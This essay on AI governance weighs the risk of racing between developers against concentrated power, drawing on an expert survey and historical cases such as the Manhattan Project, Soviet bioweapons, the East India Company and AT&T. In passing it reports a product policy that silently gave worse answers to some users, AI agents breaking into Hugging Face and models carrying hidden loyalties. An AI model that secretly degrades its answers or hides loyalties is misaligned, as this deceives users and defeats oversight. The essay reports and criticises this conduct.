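Regulation can slow every developer in a country at once, including those that would never sign an agreement. The racing model shows why companies might accept this. Each team in the model avoids precautions only because its rivals might not take them. When nobody knows anyone's capability, all teams choose the same low level of safety, so the most capable team wins. If a law forced them all up to a safety level of 0.9, the same team would still win, and the chance of disaster would fall to 10%.

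Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over AI research entirely, while leaving the companies separate.

Enforcement would be difficult because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions. The New Indian Express compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Independent evaluators inside the companies could see far more. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an essay hostile to Amodei's plan. This creates the same conflict of interest as letting companies hire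 their own auditors under the White House accord, so a regulator should choose the evaluators and control their pay.

The essay also argues that heavy rules would drive out newcomers that can't afford to comply. Rules that applied only above a certain level of capability or spending would avoid much of this. A deeper problem is that a regulator that can decide who may train a model holds some of the power that pluralists don't want any one body to have. Courts and published standards can limit that power. A law in one country also doesn't slow developers in another, which is why Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China alongside negotiations.

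Another reply is that companies may compete to be safe, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mark Zuckerberg, who did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, similarly expects customers to reward safer products.

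OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this account. But customers and recruits can reward only what they can see. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent that. But customers can't easily tell whether a developer skipped a test for biological weapons, and such a weapon would mostly harm people who aren't customers. Anthropic's policy change in February also shows that a company with a reputation for safety can loosen a promise when its rivals are close.

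Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, challenges the idea that restricting access makes AI safe. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. But he argues that if a few companies keep the best systems to themselves for that reason, they also decide who may do research and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects mainly to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set such a policy.

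He also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because fields such as medicine and aviation improved when many people could look for mistakes. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, to give independent scientists access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power.

The argument is persuasive for research on how models behave and fail, but weaker for capabilities an attacker can use immediately, since a recipe for a pathogen is equally useful to anyone who reads it. A commons could give vetted researchers access without publishing everything, although someone would then have to decide whom to admit. Sharing that decision among several universities and funders would at least prevent one company from making it alone.

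### How experts rate the dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about both kinds of danger. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy on a comparable scale.

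| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices continue unchanged | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive racing | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts rated racing and concentrated power as about equally dangerous if nothing changes. The two estimates differ by 1.4 percentage points, much less than the uncertainty in either. The average severity scores were 3.49 out of 5 for racing and 3.47 for concentrated power.

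Experts expected practical measures to cut the risk from racing by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One expert called concentrated power perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. If the experts are right, accepting more concentrated power to reduce racing would be a mistake, because ordinary policy can do more about racing.

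The study gives only modest support to that conclusion. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about mergers or the number of developers, and they left "practical measures" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. Their category for concentrated power also includes economic inequality, which makes it much broader than the risk of a small group that nobody can remove from power. The experts answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before the companies tried slowing down.

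## Historical cases in which one body controlled a powerful technology

Experts can only estimate how hard it would be to limit concentrated power over AI, but historical cases show what some organizations did when they alone held a great power, and how long others took to limit them. Two public examples are the American atomic programme and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Two private ones are the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. In each case it helps to ask who made the decisions, who could have stopped them, what they did with the power, and what ended or limited it.

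### The American atomic programme

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the effort to build an atomic bomb at a meeting on 9 October 1941. His vice president, Henry Wallace, attended and had known about the research since July, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Harry Truman, who replaced Wallace in January 1945, learned of the project only after Roosevelt died that April, by which time Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years. Truman received the full details on 25 April, according to HISTORY.com's *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009).

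About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. The project cost nearly $2 billion. Congress could have refused to pay, but Bostrom notes that only a handful of its leaders knew the project existed, and even they learned very little. In February 1944, officials told three leaders of the House of Representatives, who agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

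Truman came close to finding out about the Manhattan Project in 1943. As a senator, he was leading an investigation into waste in war spending, and he asked about an expensive plant that turned out to be part of the project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who was responsible for the project, told him it was secret and asked him not to pursue it. Truman was the senator best placed to investigate, but he dropped the matter.

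People inside the Manhattan Project had little influence over how the government used the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own attempt, and the work continued without him. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The Army held the petition back, and Truman apparently never saw it before the attacks.

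Congress debated who should control atomic energy only after the war. The War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run the programme, but many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members. The commission owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it. Almost any information about atomic energy became secret as soon as somebody produced it, even in a private laboratory.

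The law also set up a joint congressional committee, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the commission, and required the commission to keep it fully informed. This was far more oversight than the wartime project had. But the committee's members became enthusiasts for atomic energy and often pressed the commission to build more, which made them less effective at questioning its purpose than at monitoring its progress.

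Civilian custody of atomic weapons is the best evidence in favour of this arrangement. The armed forces asked to take over the bombs in 1948, and President Truman refused because he did not want a military officer deciding when to use one. The separation weakened when Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force during the Korean War and President Eisenhower moved most of the stockpile to the military later in the 1950s.

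The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule over its rivals. That suggests some restraint, but it had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. Its leaders may have doubted that so few could defeat the Soviet Union, so the monopoly was probably not a decisive lead.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons limited the power of generals but not that of the president. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) explains that the president still has sole authority to launch them. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit this power, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. The president could also overrule advisers on building weapons. In 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, and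 three of the five commissioners agreed with them, but Truman ordered the work anyway.

In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US Energy Department cancelled that decision because the process had been unfair. Other scientists who wanted to keep working on secret projects had good reason to fear that they could also lose their clearances for dissenting.

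Secrecy also concealed harm. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their knowledge. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1995 that an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) official had ordered staff in 1947 to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The AEC also reassured people living near its Nevada test site about radioactive fallout. Congress apologized and set up a compensation fund in 1990.

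Congress loosened the state monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new law ended the government's monopoly on technical data and made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from radiation.

The last two jobs were in conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* says that the AEC tried to ensure safety without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Critics thought the AEC gave growth too much weight. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had not properly considered environmental damage when licensing nuclear plants.

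*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974, giving safety regulation to one new agency and research and weapons to another. The split ended a conflict that Congress had created 20 years earlier by having the commission both promote and regulate nuclear power. The research and weapons agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The government kept its monopoly on making nuclear weapons.

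### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons around 1928, just after ratifying the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against using them in war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the Soviet government interpreted the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first. The protocol did not forbid making them, so the programme was legal.

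The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in effect from 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) told the US House of Representatives in his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections from the British draft.

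At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of its Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, the programme continued mainly because of a few senior scientists, one directorate of the military's General Staff, and senior officials of the commission overseeing the arms industry.

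Soviet biology had fallen well behind Western biology, and Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that scientists used the military value of genetic engineering to get support for the field. The scientists advising Soviet leaders on whether biological weapons were worthwhile therefore stood to gain from saying yes.

Nobody outside the leadership could have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the country had no independent courts, press or parliament. Most insiders couldn't have stopped it either. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, and Zilinskas notes that even its managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. A manager with doubts could not tell who had approved the work or whether anyone was reconsidering it.

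The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the production plants were kept ready for war, and they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. By 1990, Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The known delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concluded that the targets would have been in Europe and China. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the programme by far the largest of its kind in history.

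As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used biological weapons in a war after 1972, but in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Boris Yeltsin, who was the local party leader at the time of the leak, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

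In October 1989, the director of one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes defected to Britain and exposed the programme, according to a presentation by the University of Maryland (2013). The American and British governments had suspected a violation for years, and now they had a witness. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leaders to close the programme, but it continued.

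Politburo documents show that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it to foreign leaders. But military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo, so even he did not fully control it. Since 1986, the leadership had discussed destroying the weapons stockpiles but keeping the rest of the programme. This would have sacrificed very little, because the plants could have replaced the stockpiles within a year.

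In 1992, Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, publicly admitted that the programme existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visits, but dragged out negotiations over the details until they collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders and that nobody abroad knew whether or when the programme had ended.

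American agencies may have made the problem worse. Before and after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, they used a double agent to send the Soviet Union false information about it, including claims that it was continuing in secret. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history, linked this deception to increased Soviet production of anthrax. In his later testimony, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if Soviet leaders chose to cheat for other reasons and then made more anthrax because of the messages.

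Some evidence favours tight central control. Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons or expertise apparently spread from the Soviet biological weapons programme to other countries, despite the state's collapse. Central control can also end a programme quickly. Nixon stopped the American one by announcing a decision, and the government destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. However, Senate investigators discovered in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison against his orders. Nixon had to rely on his officials to obey him, just as Gorbachev did, but Congress was able to find out that some had not.

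### The East India Company

The East India Company is the clearest example of a private company acquiring the powers of a government, though its power came more from soldiers and taxes than from any particular technology. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757, its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of conspirators at his court. In 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where around 20 million people lived.

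The East India Company used tax revenue to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. In *The Anarchy* (2019), the historian William Dalrymple estimates that the company had about 200,000 soldiers by 1803, twice as many as the British army. Most of the company's soldiers were Indian.

The company's shareholders elected its 24 directors, who were formally in charge. But a letter from London took about six months to reach India, so an official who asked for instructions could wait a year for an answer. Officials in India therefore made many of the important decisions themselves, including decisions to go to war. Some also took large gifts from Indian rulers and returned to Britain rich.

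Parliament could have restrained the East India Company, which depended on a charter from the state, but many members of Parliament owned shares in it. From 1767 the company also had to pay the government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a reason to protect its revenue. The people it taxed had no vote in Britain, and the company defeated the Indian rulers who resisted it.

The consequences were worst during the Bengal famine of 1769–70. The company's governor, Warren Hastings, reported to the directors in 1772 that at least a third of the population had died, though historians disagree about that figure. He also reported that the company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. Officials had used force to keep up the revenue while the number of taxpayers fell.

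When the East India Company ran out of money, Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and a court in Calcutta. The directors also had to show ministers their correspondence about taxes, government and war, but ministers still couldn't give the company orders.

In 1783, British politicians disagreed over who should hold the East India Company's power if the company lost it. Charles James Fox, a senior minister, proposed putting the company under commissioners appointed by Parliament. His opponents objected that the company's thousands of well-paid jobs would become rewards for his political allies. King George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it.

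The India Act of 1784 divided power between government ministers and the directors of the East India Company. A Board of Control, made up of ministers, could direct how the company governed its territories, while the directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Each could obstruct the other, and in 1844 the directors dismissed a governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, against the government's wishes. The arrangement gave ministers and directors some protection from each other, but Indians had no say in how they were governed.

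Holding individuals to account was harder. The House of Commons impeached Hastings for corruption and abuse of power, and his trial before the House of Lords began in 1788. The trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal. It ruined him financially, which may have deterred others, but few victims could expect such a case on their behalf.

Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and closed its trading business in 1833, but the company continued to govern territory there. In 1857, a mutiny among its Indian soldiers grew into a major rebellion, and the next year Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

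The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the company for 35 years, drafted its petition against abolition. He argued that experienced administrators outside party politics would govern India better than a minister who might know nothing about the country. Mill was defending his employer, but he was right that public control did not guarantee better government. Crown rule was more accountable to Parliament but not to Indians. Under the Crown, a famine in 1876–78 killed more than five million people while the authorities limited relief spending and allowed grain exports to continue.

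### AT&T and Bell Labs

AT&T was subject to courts and regulators the whole time it was a monopoly, and it had no army. Its local telephone companies, its manufacturer, Western Electric, and its research arm, Bell Labs, formed the Bell System. In 1956, the Bell System owned or controlled 85% of local telephone facilities in the United States and 98% of long-distance facilities.

AT&T's managers decided who could connect to the telephone network. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other manufacturers. AT&T even forbade customers to attach the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, sided with the company, but an appeals court overruled the commission in 1956.

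The US Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the Bell System and split it into three competing companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department intervened on AT&T's behalf. Bell Labs had helped develop radar and encryption during the Second World War, and the Bell System also ran the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. The Defense Department supported freezing the case during the Korean War, and the secretary of defense later wrote that separating Western Electric would harm the country's vital interests.

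The attorney general then asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". The company offered to license its patents, and the two sides settled largely on those terms in January 1956. The settlement, a consent decree, required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to all but three companies, which already exchanged patents with it. AT&T also had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric. A congressional committee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit".

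Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the free licences nevertheless helped other inventors. A patent that builds on an earlier one has to cite it, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's patents. They used patents from before 1949, when the lawsuit began, because AT&T might have changed its patenting in response. They compared 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents belonging to others, matching each Bell patent to ones from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1949.

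Companies cite a patent less as it ages, so citations to both groups fell. The test was whether citations to the Bell patents fell less.

| Average citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

The difference between the two changes is 0.020 citations a year. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year, so the decree increased citations by 17%. Over six years and 7,820 patents, that is roughly 940 extra citations. The increase began in 1955, a year before the decree, which makes sense because AT&T had proposed the licences in 1954.

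Individual inventors and small, young companies gained most. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else, and the 6% could be due to chance. AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales and preferred to deal with companies that could offer patents in return, which newcomers usually could not.

Two further tests support this explanation. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not cite them more after the decree, so a general surge of interest in the technology probably did not cause the increase in citations. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not cite the patents more either, so the increase did not come from staff taking their knowledge elsewhere.

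After the decree, Bell itself built less on its old patents, which reduced the overall gain to 0.016 citations a year. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the extra patents by other companies were worth up to $5.7 billion, but this estimate assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without the licences. Citations are also an imperfect measure of innovation, because patent examiners add some of them.

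Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, although 42% of Bell's patents were most useful there. A company could now copy a Bell telephone for free, but it still couldn't sell one to Bell's local companies or connect one to their network. The journal version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. The decree therefore spread AT&T's technology without ending its control over the telephone business.

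Competitors kept complaining, and the Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Defense Department objected once more, but this time the official in charge of the case, William Baxter, refused to give in. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. These companies had to connect all long-distance providers on equal terms and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

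*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year after the breakup than expected from the trend in similar technologies, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. This gain was in AT&T's own industry, where the free licences had achieved little.

Bell Labs is the strongest argument for leaving AT&T alone. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell and founded information theory, and in 1950 it employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers. The monopoly helped make this possible because regulators let AT&T earn a steady return, so it could afford research with no immediate use. Many people feared the breakup would destroy the laboratory.

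The successor companies filed about 24% fewer patents than Watzinger and Schnitzer would otherwise have expected, but no fewer of the most important ones. Other companies more than made up for the decline. However, patents may not measure what was lost, since a basic discovery like information theory can matter enormously without leading to many patents for the company that paid for it.

AT&T's monopoly paid for the research at Bell Labs that produced the transistor. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit, which threatened AT&T with a breakup, with getting the independent semiconductor industry started, because it encouraged the company to license the transistor widely.

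### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who decided | Who could have stopped them | What they did with the power | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic programme | The president and a few officials, later with the AEC | Congress and the courts | Built and used the bomb, kept weapons under civilian control, hid radiation experiments | Laws of 1946, 1954 and 1974 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Party leaders, generals and senior scientists | Only the top leadership | Secretly broke a treaty | A defector, foreign pressure and the Soviet collapse, though perhaps not completely |
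| East India Company | Directors in London and officials in India | Parliament | Conquered and taxed much of India | Acts of Parliament from 1773 to 1858 |
| AT&T | Company managers | Regulators, the Justice Department and the courts | Paid for great research and kept competitors out | The 1956 decree and the 1984 breakup |

Whether the holder was public or private does not explain the differences in harm. Both government programmes began in secrecy, but Congress, the courts and the press could eventually investigate the American one, while Soviet citizens had no institutions that could do the same. The two companies differed just as much, since AT&T could overcharge a customer or ruin a competitor, while the East India Company could send soldiers to collect its taxes. An organization with its own armed force is much harder to restrain, and the people under it have much more to lose.

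In every case, someone had the legal authority to intervene, but that was often not enough. Secrecy kept most members of Congress from questioning the Manhattan Project, and military officials misled the Soviet leadership. Parliament knew far more about the East India Company, as the American government did about AT&T, but both had reasons to protect the companies. Britain received money from the East India Company, and the US Defense Department relied on AT&T's research. A body that depends on the organization it oversees may leave it alone even when it has all the facts.

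Outsiders or a crisis usually prompted action against the body in control. Parliament intervened in the East India Company after a financial collapse and again after a rebellion, and Western governments could confront the Soviet Union with solid evidence only after a senior scientist defected. AT&T's competitors had a commercial reason to keep complaining, and US courts could act on their complaints.

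Intervention was also slow. Parliament imposed its first serious limits on the East India Company eight years after the company began taxing Bengal, and took another 85 to remove it from power. AT&T's breakup came 35 years after the Justice Department first tried to break up its monopoly on telephone equipment. The Soviet programme violated the treaty for at least 17 years.

Abolishing or breaking up the body in control did not always disperse its power. The Crown took over the East India Company's army and territory, and the Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work. AT&T's breakup did more to spread control, since equipment makers and long-distance companies could compete for customers, but each of the seven new regional companies began with a near-monopoly on local calls in its territory.

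## Historical cases with several developers, and the limits of comparison

AT&T's breakup brought competitors into an industry that one company had run. In four other cases, several organizations already worked on the same technology or in the same industry. Two American laboratories designed nuclear weapons, and a public project and a private company both sequenced the human genome. Academics and companies took up cryptography alongside the spy agencies. In Germany, private firms kept operating after the Nazis came to power.

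### Los Alamos and Livermore

Until 1952, Los Alamos in New Mexico was the only laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was neglecting the hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, he lobbied the Atomic Energy Commission for a second laboratory to compete with it. The commission was reluctant, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998), but the Air Force supported the idea in late 1951. The new laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952.

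Los Alamos and Livermore had almost identical missions but worked in different ways. *Warhead politics* (Francis 1995) attributes this to military demand, an informal rule against duplication, congressional support for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". Because Livermore was the newcomer and could not just copy Los Alamos, it had reason to gamble on unusual designs. Its first two test explosions, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. In 1956, Teller promised the Navy a hydrogen bomb small enough for a submarine-launched missile, and Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* credits that promise with making Livermore's reputation. The first submarine with such missiles went on patrol in 1960.

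Competition widened the range of designs and improved how well they were checked. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) recommended that the laboratories keep independent design teams with different methods, so that each can review the other's work on critical problems. Such review matters more now than in the 1950s, because the United States stopped checking designs with nuclear test explosions in 1992.

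Competition also accelerated the arms race. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) reports Francis's view that the rivalry was essential to developing intercontinental missiles, which needed lighter and more powerful warheads. A Livermore scientist joked in the late 1980s that "the Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy", according to a history published by Los Alamos (Bartman, 2023).

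Washington Monthly reports a stronger claim, that competition between the laboratories produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. The dates don't fit this well, because Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a rival may have pushed Los Alamos to work faster, but Livermore's own designs came too late to help.

Speed also led to defects. By the mid-1960s, inspections had revealed that a safety mechanism in Livermore's submarine warhead could jam, and that many of the stockpiled warheads would probably have failed to explode.

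The laboratories designed weapons independently of each other, but the Atomic Energy Commission paid for both, the University of California managed both, and both served the same armed forces. They could find errors in each other's physics, but they could not stop a president from building or using a weapon. They also had common interests. In 1978, when President Carter was seeking a complete ban on nuclear tests, the directors of the two laboratories met with him together to argue against it.

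The case gives reason to doubt that nationalization would end a race between AI companies. A government that took over several developers and kept them separate so that they could check one another might also preserve the race.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international, publicly funded effort to read the full sequence of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new private company, soon named Celera, would do it in three years. The public project then moved its deadlines up. The two sides announced draft sequences together in June 2000, and the public project finished its sequence in April 2003.

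The public Human Genome Project and Celera competed on unequal terms. The public project put new data online within a day, and Celera used those data to help assemble its own sequence. Celera charged drug companies millions of dollars a year for access to its results, but let academics use them for free if they agreed not to redistribute them or use them commercially without a licence.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how these restrictions affected later research. In principle, they could discourage research because having to negotiate with an owner might put researchers off, or encourage it because an owner might have more reason to see a gene put to good use.

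Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced first. The comparison would mislead if Celera had picked the less promising genes, but NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that the two sides' different sequencing methods partly determined who reached a gene first. Williams also followed individual genes over time to see whether research on them increased once Celera's rights ended. She counted publications that linked a gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether a diagnostic test existed.

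Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. This effect lasted much longer than the rights, which covered a gene for two years at most because they lapsed when the public project sequenced it again. Genes that Celera had held still had less research and product development in 2009. One likely reason is that early papers on a gene attract more scientists to it, so a slow start is hard to make up.

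The estimate compares Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been public, not with what would have happened without Celera, when some of them might have become public later. As a rough calculation, if research on a gene otherwise goes on at a steady rate, losing 20% to 30% of it over the nine years from 2001 to 2009 is like losing 1.8 to 2.7 years of work. Celera's rights covered about 1,700 of the roughly 28,000 genes in Williams's data, or 6%, so the average loss across all the genes is six to eight weeks. If competition from Celera brought the whole public sequence forward by more than that, research overall could have gained. The public project did finish two years ahead of its original schedule, though better sequencing machines would have saved some of that time anyway.

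This case is useful for AI because it shows how a public competitor limited a private company's exclusive access without regulating it or buying its shares. The public project could do this because it was about as capable as Celera and gave its results away. But the human genome is a fixed target, so the project had to catch up only once, while a public AI developer would have to catch up with every new generation of models.

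### Cryptography and the Clipper chip

For about three decades after the Second World War, most Western experts on codes worked for governments, especially for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had found much the same method by 1974 but kept it secret until 1997. The agencies' lead on this problem was therefore only a few years once independent researchers took it up.

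In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a way to keep government access to encrypted telephone calls. It wanted manufacturers to adopt the Clipper chip, which worked as follows:

1. The chip encrypted calls with a method that the NSA had designed and kept secret.
2. Every chip had its own key. Two government agencies each kept half of it.
3. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted a short message that identified it and contained the key for that call in encrypted form.
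4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decode the message and listen to the call.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a flaw in the third step. The receiving chip checked the message with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate fake messages until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decode. Blaze's employer was one of the plan's commercial partners and had agreed to sell a telephone containing the chip.

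The plan also failed because civil liberties groups and software companies campaigned against it, and few customers wanted a telephone whose encryption the government could unlock. Customers could use other encryption instead, including Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP, which had spread abroad within days of its release in 1991. By 1996 the administration had abandoned the chip, though it kept strict export controls on strong encryption until 2000.

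Having many suppliers worked against the government here, because a plan to read everyone's calls fails if people can buy a telephone from a supplier that refuses to cooperate. Having many suppliers helps the government when an army needs only one willing contractor. Suppose again that each supplier independently has a 70% chance of refusing a demand.

| Number of suppliers | Government succeeds if one must agree | Government succeeds if all must agree |
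|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 94% | Less than 0.01% |

Having many AI developers should therefore protect people much better against a demand that every chatbot report on its users than against a demand for one obedient military system. This again assumes that suppliers decide independently, which is optimistic, since a law or a shared threat could lead them all to comply at once.

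Secret loyalties are a harder test of whether having several developers is a safeguard. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. From 1970, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they had many of the machines built so that they could read the messages. Some customers were suspicious, but *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story only in 2020. Crypto AG had rivals throughout, but they did not expose the arrangement.

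Openness worked better than competition alone. In 2006, the US government published a standard for generating random numbers that the NSA had helped write. Within about a year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in it could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. They could do this because the method was public and short enough to analyze on paper. Nobody can yet analyze an AI model's billions of parameters this way, so publishing a model exposes a hidden loyalty far less reliably.

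### German industry after 1933

The other three cases took place mostly in democracies, where companies and researchers could go to court or to the press. Germany after 1933 shows what private firms did when they lost those protections.

Historians long argued over whether big business put Hitler in power. Henry Turner's *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) largely settled the narrower question of whom big business funded. Before 1933, large companies gave most of their political funds to Hitler's conservative opponents, and most of the business community backed Paul von Hindenburg against him in the 1932 presidential election. Hitler had more support among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the unions.

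Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, accepts Turner's findings but argues that a concentrated economy gave Hitler several advantages between January 1933, when he became chancellor, and August 1934. The Nazis held only three of the 11 cabinet posts at the start of that period, and the army did not swear a personal oath to Hitler until the end of it.

Germany's largest companies could offer the Nazis money and access to a great many people, and they also had a lot to lose. At a meeting on 20 February 1933, Hitler promised several dozen leading industrialists that he would destroy the Marxists and rearm Germany, and they gave three million marks. The chemical company IG Farben employed 120,000 people and owned newspapers. From August 1933, the arms maker Krupp dismissed workers who refused to give the Nazi salute.

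Cartels, agreements among companies to fix prices or divide markets, gave the German state a ready-made way to direct whole industries. Germany had about 2,100 of them in 1930. A decree of July 1933 let the economics minister force companies to join cartels, and another in 1936 made the cartels part of the state's administration.

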